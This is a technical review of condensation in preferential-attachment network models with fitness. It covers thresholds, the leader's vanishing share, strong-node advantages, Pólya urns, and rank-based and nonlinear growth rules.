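In the a = 2 family, a small increase in every node's b can prevent condensation. With b = f, the average is 1/2 and half the contested links condense. Adding a constant c to every node's b raises the average by 3c/2, so condensation disappears once c reaches 1/3. For comparison, the fittest possible node has b = 1 before c is added. The extra popularity barely affects a node that already has many links, but newcomers are numerous and most are unfit, so together they receive enough of the contested links to prevent the surplus.

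Other changes to the model affect the condition for condensation less. Fountoulakis and Iyer let each link's contribution to a node's attraction depend on the neighbour's fitness as well as the node's own, so that a citation from a good paper, for example, can help more than one from a poor paper. Condensation still occurs under a condition of the same form, with f replaced by the average contribution over possible neighbours. *Bose-Einstein Condensation in Random Directed Networks*, by Sotolongo-Costa and Rodgers, gives every node one fitness for receiving links and another for sending them, and lets existing nodes link to each other. In that model too, whether the network condenses depends on the fitness distribution.

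### Fitness without an upper limit

If fitness has no upper limit, no value of L can work, because some newcomers will always have f above it. Borgs and colleagues prove that the share of all link ends held by nodes in any fixed range of fitness then falls to the share those nodes brought themselves. The remaining link ends, half of the total, go to ever fitter nodes. Iyer finds the same for the more general rule, and also finds that the proportion of nodes that never receive a link tends to 1. *On a sufficient condition for explosion in CMJ branching processes* (2023) uses the term "extreme condensation" for this kind of outcome.

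The unbounded case is awkward for applications because two of the most common choices for a varying quality, the exponential and log-normal distributions, have no upper limit. Viakhirev notes that both fall outside the conditions of the theorem on when L exists, and that in an actual random network the highest fitness drawn so far takes the place of h. Borgs and colleagues call the unbounded case "rather uninteresting", and mathematically it perhaps is.

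Suppose fitness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% of the average. The curve has no upper end, so the theorem applies and all contested links condense as the network grows without limit. But if the distribution is cut off at the highest fitness so far, links cannot condense until that value is more than twice the average. A node that fit would be more than 100 standard deviations above the average, and a network would need more than 10^2,000 nodes to expect one.

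## Does any single node keep a finite share?

The proofs of condensation do not show how many nodes hold the condensed links. Bianconi and Barabási assigned them all to the fittest node and called the result a "winner-takes-all" phase. Their evidence was that the largest node's share of links stayed steady in simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 nodes.

But the simulations measured the most connected node, while the claim is about the fittest one, which is rarely the same node. Fitness is random, so the fittest of a million nodes is equally likely to be any of them. Half the time it joined during the network's last doubling in size, in which case it has had time to roughly double its initial links. By the time it has many more, fitter nodes will probably have joined. The claim therefore fails as stated. It is still an open question whether the most connected node, whichever it is at the time,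 keeps a finite share.

### Records and long-lasting leaders

In *Dynamics of condensation in growing complex networks*, Ferretti and Bianconi (2008) acknowledged the difficulty and looked for the condensate among the records, nodes that were fitter than every earlier node when they arrived. Records become rarer as the network grows, and a network of a million nodes has had only about 14. A record that arrives when there are n nodes has a 1/c chance of still being the fittest when there are cn nodes.

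They then reduced the competition to two nodes, a leader with K links and a new record with one, and assigned each new link to one of them by the fitness rule. The chance that the record takes the lead before the next record arrives falls as a power of K, with an exponent of at least 1. Ferretti and Bianconi found the same kind of decline in 10,000 networks simulated for 100,000 steps. They also calculated that an established leader has a positive chance of never being overtaken by a later record. They therefore expected that, below the critical temperature, one node would hold a finite fraction of the links for a long time, and that it would typically not be the fittest.

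The weakness of Ferretti and Bianconi's test is that it requires a record to overtake the leader before a fitter node arrives. Suppose a record is 20% fitter than the leader and arrives when the network has grown tenfold since the leader arrived. By the overtaking formula, the network must grow another 100,000-fold before the record catches up. The chance that no fitter node arrives in that time is 1 in 100,000, so the test would almost always count this record as a failure. The record still overtakes the leader, long after it has stopped being the fittest node.

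Godrèche and Luck (2010), in *On leaders and condensates in a growing network*, identified this gap between the two time scales as what was missing from the earlier work. They followed the leader, the node with the largest degree at a given time, and found that it usually joined the network very early. The leader is also usually a former record. This is true in about 87% of cases at the critical temperature, and in more at lower temperatures.

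New leaders keep appearing, but extremely slowly. Godrèche and Luck estimate that the number of different leaders grows as ln ln n, the logarithm of the logarithm of network size. In their simulations, the proportion of nodes within a small distance x of the top fitness is proportional to x². Under that distribution, a network would gain one or two new leaders as it grows from a million nodes to a trillion, and another one or two by 10^24. If all nodes have equal fitness, new leaders eventually stop appearing. *Statistics of leaders and lead changes in growing networks* (2009) finds that such a network has about two different leaders on average over its whole history.

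Godrèche and Luck also measured how the condensed share divides. At T = 0.2, where fitness ranges from about 0.007 to 1, in theory the condensate holds 44% of all link ends. Averaging over 100,000 runs and extrapolating to infinite size, they estimated that the largest node has 23% and the second largest 5%. The largest node's share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. They concluded that the condensate consists of infinitely many nodes, each with a finite but fluctuating share, and that the shares fall off quickly from one node to the next.

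### Three grades of condensation

These accounts differ on what condensation means for individual nodes. *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness* (Freeman and Jordan, 2020) defines the possibilities separately. Its definitions start from the set of all nodes whose fitness is within a distance x of the upper limit h.

- Condensation occurs if the expected link share of these nodes together stays above some positive level as the network grows, and that level does not fall to zero as x shrinks.
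- Extensive condensation occurs if the same is true of the largest single node among them. It need not be the same node at different times.
- Persistent-hub condensation occurs if one fixed node of fitness h has an expected link share that stays above a positive level for ever.

Persistent-hub condensation implies extensive condensation, which implies condensation. In non-extensive condensation, the nodes near the top of the fitness range together keep a finite share, but the share of even the largest node tends to zero.

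In a network whose nodes all have equal fitness, one node eventually takes a permanent lead, but its share of the links still falls toward zero as the network grows. A persistent hub therefore does not by itself imply condensation.

In these terms, Godrèche and Luck predicted extensive condensation without a persistent hub. Ferretti and Bianconi's permanent winner is close to persistent-hub condensation, but its fitness is below h. The analogy with a Bose gas could not have settled whether a single node keeps a finite share, because such a gas can condense in more than one way. *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* (Dereich, Mailler and Mörters, 2016) cites work on the free Bose gas in which a single energy level holds a finite fraction of the particles below a certain temperature, while the condensate spreads across many levels over an intermediate temperature range.

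The growth law already rules out a permanent winner with a finite share. With L equal to h, a node's growth exponent is f/h, which is below 1 for every actual node, so every fixed node's share eventually tends to zero. This can take a very long time. A node whose fitness is 5% below the limit loses half its share only when the network grows about a millionfold. (A single strong node among equal rivals is a different case, because nobody fitter ever arrives.)

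That leaves extensive condensation. Each leader loses its share eventually, but its successor might by then have a share just as large.

### The largest node's share tends to zero

The first rigorous evidence against this came from a modified model. *Preferential attachment with fitness* (Dereich, 2016) replaced the history-dependent denominator of the fitness rule with a sequence of numbers fixed in advance. Each existing node then gains links independently of the others, at a rate that still depends on its fitness and the links it has received.

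Dereich distinguished a "winner-takes-all" outcome, in which finitely many nodes make up the condensate, from a "travelling wave", in which their number grows without limit. He proved that the travelling wave occurs in this variant. The result needs a carefully chosen sequence, because the condensate and the ordinary nodes hold comparable shares only if the sequence closely approximates the original denominator. Dereich expected the original model to behave the same way but could not prove it.

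Dereich and colleagues then proved that in the original model, with one link per newcomer, the largest node's share of links tends to zero in probability. This means that the chance of any node holding more than a given share, such as 1%, approaches zero as the network grows. The proof assumes that fitness has a power-law tail at the top, so that the proportion of newcomers within a distance x of h falls roughly as x^q as x shrinks, with a tail exponent q above 1. The family with density (a + 1)(1 − f)^a has q = a + 1, so the result covers the case a = 2, in which q = 3 and a quarter of all link ends condense.

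This rules out extensive condensation, and therefore persistent-hub condensation, for these distributions. Condensation still occurs, so it must be non-extensive. For this reason, Dereich and colleagues call the name "winner-takes-all phase" "heavily misleading". They also say that their theorem contradicts Godrèche and Luck's conclusion.

The result does not require the entry ratio r to be 1. The model allows an event to add a link end to an existing node, a newcomer with one link end, or both, so r can take any positive value. The network condenses when rI is below 1, which happens more easily when newcomers bring few links. Even when the network condenses, no node keeps a finite share.

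The proof treats each node as a family and each of its link ends as a member. Every member produces offspring at a rate equal to the family's fitness, and in the original model each birth adds one member to the family and starts a new family with one member. Taking the births in order reproduces the network's growth. The process runs in continuous time, and the time it takes to reach n nodes grows roughly as ln n. The remaining difficulty is that the times at which families begin depend on everything that happened before.

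Dereich and colleagues then count the largest families. In a condensing network, the average number of nodes above a given degree is inversely proportional to that degree. If on average one node has a degree above some large value D, then two have degrees above D/2, four above D/4, and so on. Each band between one threshold and the next therefore has twice as many nodes as the band above it, with about half as many links per node, so every band holds about the same number of links, roughly 0.7D.

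Ten such bands together hold about 7D. The count near the top does not limit the number of bands, so more of them fit between the leader and the ordinary nodes as the network grows. The leader's degree stays comparable to D while the total grows past any fixed multiple of D, so the leader's share tends to zero.

The degree distribution shows the same pattern. Nodes of fitness f have a degree exponent of 1 + L/f, which is close to 2 for the fittest nodes in a condensing network because their f almost equals L. At an exponent of exactly 2, nodes with degrees from 1,000 to 2,000 hold as many links in total as nodes with degrees from 2,000 to 4,000.

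### How old and how fit is the leader?

When fitness is evenly spread, the node with the best combination of early arrival and high fitness arrives at about position ln n in a network of n nodes, or about 14th in a network of a million.

When the tail exponent is 3, very fit nodes are rarer, and the best of the first b arrivals falls short of the maximum fitness by about 1/b^(1/3) instead of 1/b. By the same calculation, the best compromise is b = (ln n/3)³, which is about 98 for a million nodes.

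Dereich and colleagues prove that the leader's position in the order of arrival is (ln n)^q multiplied by a random factor, whose distribution converges as the network grows. For tail exponent q = 3 and a million nodes, (ln n)³ is about 2,600, so the leader is typically one of the first few thousand nodes. The rough calculation suggests that it usually comes from the early part of that range.

The difference between its fitness and the maximum of 1, multiplied by ln n, approaches a gamma distribution with mean q. The table applies these results to tail exponent 3, using ln n in place of the continuous clock, so the figures are approximate.

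| Nodes in the network | Best compromise for the leader's arrival | (ln n)³ | Leader's average shortfall in fitness | Typical shortfall of the fittest node present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98th | 2,600 | 22% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 330th | 8,900 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 780th | 21,000 | 11% | 0.01% |

The leader of a million-node network is therefore well below the maximum fitness. Thousands of nodes are fitter (about 1% of new nodes have a fitness within 22% of the maximum), but nearly all of them arrived too late to have caught up.

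Borgs and colleagues left open how quickly fitter nodes take over. For power-law tails, these formulas give the answer for the leader. In a network of a million nodes, the leader is typically about the hundredth node to arrive, and in a network of a trillion, it is still typically somewhere before the thousandth.

### Why the decline looks constant

The theorem gives no rate for the decline. In Dereich's variant, however, the condensate as a whole outweighs a typical leading node by a factor proportional to ln ln n. If the original model behaves the same way, the leader's share shrinks roughly as 1/(ln ln n).

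| Nodes in the network | Leader's share, compared with its share at 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 79% |
| 1 million | 74% |
| 1 billion | 64% |
| 1 trillion | 58% |
| 10^100 | 36% |

On this estimate, the share halves only when the network reaches about 10^21 nodes. Over the range that Bianconi and Barabási simulated, it falls by about a fifth. They did only 30 runs at the largest size. If the share varied between runs about as much as Godrèche and Luck measured, the average was uncertain by about 8% of its value, so a plot could easily fail to show the decline.

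Real finite networks may not follow this curve, because it describes the leading behaviour at very large sizes. Godrèche and Luck found that, at low temperatures, the leader's average share first approaches 31% of link ends and then rises towards 43% as the network grows. In single runs at T = 0.2, the share fluctuates strongly at first and then almost freezes once the network has around 90 nodes. Anyone watching such a run would reasonably conclude that the leader's position was permanent.

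Their extrapolation has the same problem. They plotted the average shares against 1/(ln n)² and read off the value at zero, which corresponds to infinite size. If a quantity shrinks as slowly as 1/(ln ln n), a straight line through the available points still gives a value well above zero at infinite size. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Dereich warns that simulations of moderate size cannot show the wave, and his formulas suggest roughly how large a network is needed. For tail exponent 3, about three quarters of the condensed links eventually belong to nodes that arrived between positions (ln n)³ and (ln n)⁶. In a network of a million nodes, the upper end of that range is about 7 million, which is larger than the network. In a network of a billion nodes, it is about 79 million, so the range fits inside the network.

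The theorem does not imply that a leader's share is small in a network of a million or a billion nodes, so the physicists' description of a long-lasting leader with a large share can be accurate at any size anyone will observe. Their mistake was to assume that it also holds at infinite size.

### What remains unproved

The theorem limits the largest node but does not describe how the other nodes share the condensed links. In *Emergence of Condensation in Kingman's Model of Selection and Mutation*, Dereich and Mörters (2012) proved that the condensate in Kingman's simpler model of evolution forms a wave with the shape of a gamma distribution, and conjectured that the same shape appears in many other models. In a network, such a wave would have few links near the maximum fitness, because hardly any nodes are that fit yet, and few far below it, because those nodes grow too slowly. Most of the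 links would belong to nodes whose fitness falls short of the maximum by an amount that shrinks as 1/(ln n).

Dereich proved that the condensate has a gamma shape in his variant. For the original model this is still a conjecture, and Dereich, Mailler and Mörters propose a shape parameter of q + 1 instead of q. The obstacle is that their proof examines a span of arrival times wide enough to include the leading node but not all the nodes that contribute to the condensate.

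The theorem also leaves out distributions whose tails fall faster than any power. For example, if f/(h − f) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, then I is 1/2 and a quarter of all link ends condense, just as in the a = 2 family. But very fit nodes are far rarer. With h = 1, about 1 in 66 million newcomers has fitness above 0.9, compared with 1 in 1,000 when a = 2. The proof therefore does not rule out a node that keeps a finite share in this case.

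Mailler and colleagues later extended the analysis of the largest node to a broad class of such tails. They found that leaders come from a wider span of arrival times than under a power law, which suggests more sharing at the top. However, their method assumes that the nth node arrives on the continuous clock at time (ln n)/λ, for some constant λ, plus a random amount that settles to a fixed value. This holds in the fit-get-richer phase, but nobody had established it for condensing networks, where the growth of the whole population is poorly understood. In 2020, Freeman and Jordan still described the behaviour for tails outside the power-law class as unknown, but they proved extensive condensation under a different growth rule, in which each newcomer samples several nodes and links to the fittest.

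## How large must an advantage be?

When fitness follows a continuous distribution, even a very strong node eventually loses its share of the links, because fitter newcomers keep arriving. *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks* and *Evolution of networks* (Dorogovtsev and Mendes, 2001) consider instead a single node that is fitter than the rest and that no newcomer ever matches. They work out how fit that node must be to keep a finite share of the links permanently. The required fitness depends on how many links newcomers bring.

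### One strong node among equals

In the original model, where r = 1, if each step adds 100 contested link ends and 100 that belong to newcomers, a node with 1% of all link ends has to gain 2 per step to keep that share. If it is only as fit as the others, it gains 1 of the contested link ends, and if it is 5% fitter, it gains about 1.05. To gain 2, it has to be more than twice as fit as the rest.

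For any entry ratio, a node must win 1 + r times its proportional part of the contested links just to stand still. It can therefore hold a finite share only if

g > 1 + r

The advantage must be larger than the entry ratio, so a 5% advantage is enough only if newcomers bring fewer than 5 link ends for every 100 contested ones.

Below the threshold, the strong node's degree grows as t^(g/(1 + r)), which is slower than the network. Above it, the share rises until the node's own weight holds it back. A node with link share x wins a fraction gx/(1 + (g − 1)x) of the contested links, because its extra fitness also enlarges the sum in the denominator of the fitness rule. The share stops rising when that fraction equals (1 + r)x, and solving for x gives

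final link share = (g − 1 − r)/((1 + r)(g − 1))

| Relative fitness g | r = 1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | none | none | 59% |
| 1.2 | none | none | 88% |
| 1.5 | none | 40% | 94% |
| 2 | none | 60% | 96% |
| 3 | 25% | 70% | 97% |
| 10 | 44% | 78% | 98% |

However fit the node is, its share of link ends cannot exceed 1/(1 + r), because the rest belong to new nodes as they arrive. When r is very small, even a modest fitness advantage gives the node most of that maximum share.

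Dorogovtsev and Mendes stress that the final share does not depend on how many links the strong node started with. Their derivation follows average degrees and so leaves out chance, but chance does not change the final share. In the continuous-time version of the model, where each link end produces new ones at a rate equal to its node's fitness, the strong node grows at rate g. All the others together would grow at rate 1 + r on their own, because each link they gain also brings in r link ends on new nodes. The strong node's new links bring in new nodes too, so if g is the larger rate, the others' total settles at a fixed multiple of the strong node's degree, and the whole network grows at rate g. A bad start delays this but does not change the final proportions. If 1 + r is the larger rate, a bad start has a permanent effect.

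Once a strong node holds a finite share of the links, the degrees of ordinary nodes grow more slowly, as t^(1/g), whatever the entry ratio. With r = 1 and g = 3, they grow as the cube root of network size instead of the square root, and the proportion of nodes with degree k falls as 1/k⁴ instead of 1/k³, so ordinary nodes become less unequal. Dorogovtsev and Mendes joke that if Bill Gates or a tsar captured the world, the distribution of wealth would become fairer. They also point out that the strong node only intercepts new links and takes none from other nodes.

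The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite network size. With r = 1, a strong node that starts with 1% of link ends has about 0.7% after its network has grown a thousandfold if g = 1.9, and about 1.3% if g = 2.1. As growth continues, the share tends to zero in the first case and to 4.5% in the second, but these limits would be hard to guess from the shares at that size.

### What counts as entry

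The entry ratio is hard to observe directly, but in this model it affects the degree distribution. If all nodes are equally fit, the proportion with degree k falls as a power of k with exponent 2 + r. The threshold for g is therefore that exponent minus 1.

*Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks* makes a rough estimate of this kind for the web. A new page typically appears with one incoming link, from its institution's home page or another page by the same person, while around ten links go elsewhere. That makes r about 0.1 and the exponent about 2.1, matching the value measured for incoming links. Taken at face value, this would mean that a page needs an advantage of only 10%. The inference is shaky because the estimate leaves out the ageing and deletion of pages, and the measured exponent comes from a web whose pages are certainly not equally fit.

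Newcomers can also dilute a strong node's share without bringing any links. In a citation network, a new paper starts with no citations, so counting citations alone would make r zero. But the paper can still attract a first citation, so the model adds a fixed bonus to every node's count. *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks* shows that this bonus has the same effect as links brought on arrival. If it equals the number of references in a new paper, the threshold is 2, as in the original model. As the bonus grows, preferential attachment matters less and the threshold rises. Dorogovtsev and colleagues note that the threshold is infinite when the equal-node network has an exponential degree distribution, as it does without preferential attachment. In that case, no single node can hold a finite share.

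### How long a small edge takes

A small edge can lead to a large share, but the share approaches its final value extremely slowly. According to Dorogovtsev and Mendes, the gap between the current share and the final one shrinks as a power of network size, with exponent (g − 1 − r)/g. For r = 0.02 and g = 1.05, the exponent is 0.03/1.05, or about 0.029. Each halving of the gap therefore takes about 35 doublings of network size, enough to grow a network from a thousand nodes to 34 trillion.

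The share has to climb from its starting value before it can get close to its final value. The table gives both times for a 5% advantage. The last column comes from solving the growth equation for the share.

| Entry ratio r | Final link share | Doublings to halve the remaining gap | Doublings to get from a 1% share to half the final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or more | none | – | – |
| 0.04 | 19% | 105 | 440 |
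| 0.02 | 59% | 35 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 79% | 26 | 160 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 21 | 136 |
| 0 | 100% | 21 | 134 |

No real network doubles in size 200 times, so with an advantage this small, no real network would reach the final share that the equations predict. What happens over the first ten or twenty doublings matters much more.

Over that span, the entry ratio r matters more than the node's advantage. Suppose a node starts with half of all link ends and the network then grows about a thousandfold. If r = 1, an ordinary node ends up with 1.6% of them and a node with a 5% advantage with 1.8%. If r = 0.02, they end up with about 44% and 51%. Lowering the entry ratio preserves most of the initial share for both nodes, and the advantage adds seven percentage points.

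A node that starts small takes longer to reach a given share of the links. At r = 0.02 its share grows roughly as t^0.029 while it is still small, so a node with a tenth as many links as an equally strong one needs about 113 more doublings of t to reach the same share. Early luck can easily make a tenfold difference to the number of links held by a node that arrives with only one.

### Several strong nodes

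If several nodes are equally strong, the threshold stays the same and the formula gives their combined share. *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks* states this result for any fixed number of strong nodes. Ten nodes with a 5% edge at r = 0.02 end up with 59% between them, the same share that one such node would have alone.

Chance determines how the strong nodes divide their joint share. Because they are equally fit, whenever one of them gains a link, each node's chance of being the one that gains it is proportional to its degree. This is the classic Pólya urn, in which the proportions settle at random values. If two strong nodes start with one link end each, every division of their joint share is equally likely, so in half of all cases the larger node gets more than three quarters of it. With a joint share of 59%, a typical outcome is 44% for one node and 15% for the other.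 If the first node already has nine link ends when the second arrives with one, the first gets nine tenths of the joint share on average.

Among strong nodes of unequal fitness, only the fittest keeps a finite share. *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks* points out that reaching this share may take a very long time if the node is only slightly fitter than the previous leader. Once a strong node has reached its final share, its degree grows in proportion to the network. The degree of a latecomer that is 1% fitter then grows as t^1.01, so the network must double 100 times for the latecomer's share to double. Any latecomer less fit than the leader loses share, even if its fitness is well above 1 + r.

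When equally strong newcomers keep arriving, Dorogovtsev and Mendes find that the threshold is "smeared": the strong class's share rises smoothly with g, and no individual node keeps a finite share. In the original model, when 1% of newcomers have a 5% edge, they end up with 1.05% of link ends. At r = 0.02, the same equations give them 59.5%. Each existing strong node's share then falls so slowly that it takes about 3,000 doublings to halve, so in practice nobody could tell that there is no permanent winner.

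### When the rivals also differ

So far the ordinary nodes have all had the same fitness. If their fitness varies, a single outsider can hold a finite share when its own fitness f exceeds L, the constant in the growth law for the other nodes, because its growth exponent f/L is then above 1. Suppose the other nodes' fitness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At r = 1, L is 1.255, so the outsider must be 25.5% fitter than the best possible rival and about 2.5 times as fit as the average one. At r = 1/4, L is about 1.007, so the outsider needs to be only 0.7% fitter than the best possible rival, though still about twice as fit as the average one.

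*Features and heterogeneities in growing network models* (2011) uses the same method to find where links condense, adding a single node to the network and determining which fitness would give it the largest share of links in the long run. In the fitness model, this is the upper limit, h, even when no ordinary node reaches it. The case of a single strong node is therefore closely related to that of a continuous distribution, and the same minimum advantage applies to both.

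Dereich and colleagues prove that, for a continuous distribution and an adjustable entry ratio, links condense when

r E[f/(h − f)] < 1

As in the original model, Jensen's inequality makes this average at least as large as it would be if every node had the average fitness, here written F. Condensation therefore requires r F/(h − F) to be below 1, which rearranges to

h > (1 + r)F

Condensation requires the fittest possible node to be more than 1 + r times as fit as the average node. This is the same threshold as for a single strong node, but relative to the average node instead of an ordinary one. It extends the factor of two found earlier for the original model. The bound follows from Dereich and colleagues' condition but is not one of their theorems.

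Meeting the bound does not guarantee condensation. If fitness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is twice the average, which satisfies the bound for every r below 1. Yet the network does not condense for any positive r, because too many newcomers have fitness close to h. In the family with density (a + 1)(1 − f)^a, setting a = 1/2 makes h 2.5 times the average. The bound then allows any r below 1.5, but condensation requires r below 0.5.

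For a population of nearly equal nodes, let fitness be

f = 1 − 0.05u

where u lies between 0 and 1 and has density 3u². The weakest possible node is 5% below the maximum and the average one 3.75% below it. Only one newcomer in a thousand comes within half a percent of the top. Since h = 1, f/(h − f) equals 20/u − 1. The average of 1/u is 3/2, so the average of the whole expression is 29. Links therefore condense only if r is below 1/29, or about 3.4%. (The Jensen bound alone would have allowed 3.9%.)

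At r = 0.02, 42% of the contested links, or 41% of all link ends, condense onto nodes with fitness arbitrarily close to the maximum, even though no node is more than 5.3% fitter than any other. At r = 1, the same population is far from condensing. When fitness differences are narrower, condensation requires even less entry. If fitness ranges over 1% instead of 5%, r must be below about 0.0067, and in general the limit is roughly two thirds of the range.

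Dereich and colleagues' theorem on the largest node also applies to this distribution, so no single node keeps a finite share of the links, however low the entry ratio is, as long as it is positive. The condensation is also slow. At r = 0.02, the network must double in size about 27 times before a node close to the top has twice the degree of an average node of the same age.

### The closed population

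With r = 0, newcomers bring no links, and the network grows only by adding contested links to a fixed set of nodes. The threshold drops to g > 1, and the formula gives the strong node a final share of 100%, however small its advantage, as long as that advantage lasts.

*A note on Pólya urns* (Janson, 2025) gives a short proof for urns in which some colours add more balls than others. A 5% edge corresponds to adding 21 balls whenever black is drawn and 20 whenever white is drawn. In continuous time, the two colours grow independently, each exponentially at its own rate. The ratio of white to black therefore shrinks exponentially to zero with probability 1. If both colours add the same number of balls, the ratio settles at a random value, and either colour can end up ahead.

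*Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) notes that the colours still evolve independently when the number of added balls is random. The advantage then depends on the average number of balls added for each colour. *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) accordingly defines the dominant colours as those with the highest expected reinforcement, so an advantage has to hold only on average, not in every round.

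The fitter side is guaranteed to win eventually, but it may take a long time. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2014) studies two agents who compete for units of wealth under the fitness rule. It defines a contest's duration as the time of the last tie, after which one agent leads for good. When the two are equally fit, the chance that a contest lasts beyond time t falls as 1/√t, so making t a hundred times larger makes the chance ten times smaller. When one agent is fitter, that chance falls no faster than t^(−(g − 1)x), where x is the fitter agent's starting wealth. With a 5% edge (g = 1.05) and one starting unit, the same increase in t may reduce the chance by only about a fifth.

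A slight edge can make very long contests more common than no edge at all, an effect Jiang and colleagues call the "struggle of the fittest". Between equals, whoever gets ahead early usually stays ahead, so the last tie comes soon. But if one agent is slightly fitter and the other gets ahead early, the fitter one is certain to catch up eventually, and the last tie can come extremely late.

The random factors from continuous time show how often this happens. Suppose both agents start with one unit and one has a 5% advantage. When they hold a million units in total, the less fit agent is still ahead in about 34% of cases. At a trillion units, it is ahead in about 21%.

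Larger starting holdings reduce the role of luck. If each agent starts with 100 units, chance typically shifts the ratio between them by about 14%, and a 5% edge offsets that once their holdings have grown about 17-fold. The fitter agent's share still rises slowly, from 50% to about 58% after ten doublings of total holdings and to 90% after about 66.

In a closed population, if the advantage disappears after ten doublings, the fitter agent keeps its 58% on average, because equally fit members have no tendency to gain or lose share. If new agents kept entering, its share would start to shrink again, so it would need a lasting advantage to keep its share.

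## Which growth rules make small advantages decisive or harmless?

The thresholds and waiting times so far assume that nodes gain links in proportion to fitness times degree. Other equally plausible growth rules can make a 5% advantage almost worthless or as valuable as a 500% advantage.

### Choice by rank

In Freeman and Jordan's model, a new node samples R existing nodes, each with a chance proportional to its degree, and links to the fittest. R can be fixed or vary at random between new nodes. Only the order of the fitnesses matters, so a node that is 0.1% fitter than the rest of the sample is certain to get the link. By contrast, under the original rule, if a link goes to one of two nodes of equal degree and one is 5% fitter, the fitter node gets it 51.2% of the time.

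Suppose that 1% of newcomers are fitter than all the others, by any margin, and let x be the long-run link share of the ordinary nodes. Each step adds two link ends. The newcomer's own end belongs to an ordinary node 99% of the time. The contested end goes to an ordinary node only if all R sampled nodes are ordinary, which has probability x^R. In the long run, therefore,

2x = 0.99 + x^R

With R = 2, x is 0.9, so the fitter 1% of nodes end up with 10% of all link ends. With R = 3, they end up with 39%, and their share, starting from 1%, gets halfway to that level after the network has doubled in size about nine times. In the original model, the same group ends up with 1.05% if it has a 5% fitness advantage and 7.3% if it is twice as fit.

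Freeman and Jordan prove that links condense when the mean of R exceeds 2, assuming that the mean of R² is finite. Their argument traces a link end's fitness back in time. One end of each link is attached to the newcomer that added it, whose fitness is a single random draw. The other end is attached to the fittest of R candidates, each of which the newcomer found through an existing link end. A sampled link end is equally likely to be either kind, so it leads back to R/2 earlier ones on average.

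If R/2 is 1 or less, this tree of candidates dies out, and the winner is the best of a limited number of draws. If R/2 is above 1, the tree has a positive chance of branching back to the early stages of the network. The winner is then the best of a very large number of draws, so its fitness is very close to h.

The equation for x also gives the size of the condensate. Nodes below a cut-off just short of h make up almost all newcomers, so the 0.99 in the equation becomes 1. With R = 3, this gives x = 0.618, so the condensate holds the other 38% of all link ends.

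The threshold of 2 matches the one in the original model, where a single strong node needs a relative fitness above 2. While the fittest node's share is small, it appears in a sample of R about R times as often as in a sample of one, and it wins whenever it appears, so it grows as if it were R times as fit as its rivals.

Unlike in the original model, this condensation is extensive, meaning that at any late time some node may hold a substantial share of all links. With R = 3, the degree of a node that sets a new fitness record grows as t^1.5, faster than the network, so a record holder that arrives at position s gains a substantial share once the network has about s³ nodes. In general, Freeman and Jordan find that the leader of a network of n nodes arrived at around position n^((R − 2)/R), where R denotes its mean value. For R = 3, the leader is about the 100th node in a network of a million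 and the 10,000th in a network of a trillion.

Freeman and Jordan prove that every fixed node's share tends to zero, so there is no persistent hub. If the next record arrives when the network is twice as large, it takes the lead when the network is about eight times as large. A fitter node can also take a long time to gain the lead. A record that arrives 100th typically does so only after about three earlier, less fit records have led in succession.

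A small fitness advantage has its full effect only if it changes a node's rank. If fitness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and R = 3, a node of fitness 0.5 has a growth exponent of 0.10, and one that is 5% fitter has 0.11, because few nodes lie between them. If all the ordinary nodes are within 5% of each other, the same 5% advantage moves the least fit of them above all the others.

The outcome also depends on how the newcomer chooses among the sampled nodes. Freeman and Jordan describe an earlier model by Malyshkin and Paquette that ignores fitness, in which the newcomer links to the sampled node with the highest degree. One node eventually takes the lead permanently, and if R is above 2, it keeps a finite share of the links. When newcomers choose the fittest candidate instead, later arrivals can displace the leader.

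### Weaker and stronger feedback

If we replace degree k in the original rule with k^γ, feedback is weaker than proportional when γ is below 1 and stronger when γ is above 1.

*On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) studies this rule for two agents of different fitness with no newcomers. If γ is 1 or less, the fitter agent is certain to eventually take a permanent lead. If γ is above 1, the less fit agent has a positive chance of winning, and from some point on the winner gets every new unit.

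The size of the fitter agent's lead also depends on γ. Suppose it holds ρ times as much as its rival. It then gains gρ^γ units for each unit the rival gains, so the ratio stays the same when

ρ = g^(1/(1 − γ))

The two agents drift towards this ratio from either side when γ is below 1, and away from it when γ is above 1, where it becomes a tipping point. The table gives the values for a 5% advantage.

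| γ | Typical outcome for the agent with a 5% edge |
|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 1.05 times its rival's holdings |
| 0.5 | Settles at 1.10 times |
| 0.8 | Settles at 1.28 times |
| 0.9 | Settles at 1.63 times |
| 1 | The ratio grows without limit |
| 1.1 | Loses if its rival starts with more than 1.63 times as much |
| 1.5 | Loses if its rival starts with more than 1.10 times as much |
| 2 | Loses if its rival starts with more than 1.05 times as much |

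For film actors and neuroscience co-authors, γ was measured at 0.8. At that value, a 5% edge grows to a 28% lead and then stops growing. Small errors in measuring γ therefore matter a great deal when it is close to 1. In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) examine values of γ near 1 and find that monopoly emerges through hierarchical states between the weaker and stronger regimes.

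When feedback is stronger than proportional, luck can easily outweigh a small fitness edge. In the continuous-time model with γ = 2, an agent with a 5% edge has about a 52% chance of becoming the monopolist if both agents start with one unit. That chance rises to about 72% if both start with 100 units and about 97% if both start with 1,000. But at γ = 2, a 5% larger starting stock helps as much as a 5% fitness edge, so these results depend heavily on the assumption of equal starting stocks.

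Unequal fitness can make these contests longer, as it can under proportional feedback. Jiang and colleagues show that at γ = 2, the chance that the last tie comes after time t falls as 1/t^1.5 when the agents are equally fit, but more slowly, as 1/t, when one is fitter. A less fit agent that gets ahead early may stay close to the tipping point for a long time before the outcome is clear.

In a growing network with γ below 1, degrees grow only as powers of ln t, so every node's share tends to zero. The overtaking formula still holds, but a later node with a 5% advantage can never get far ahead.

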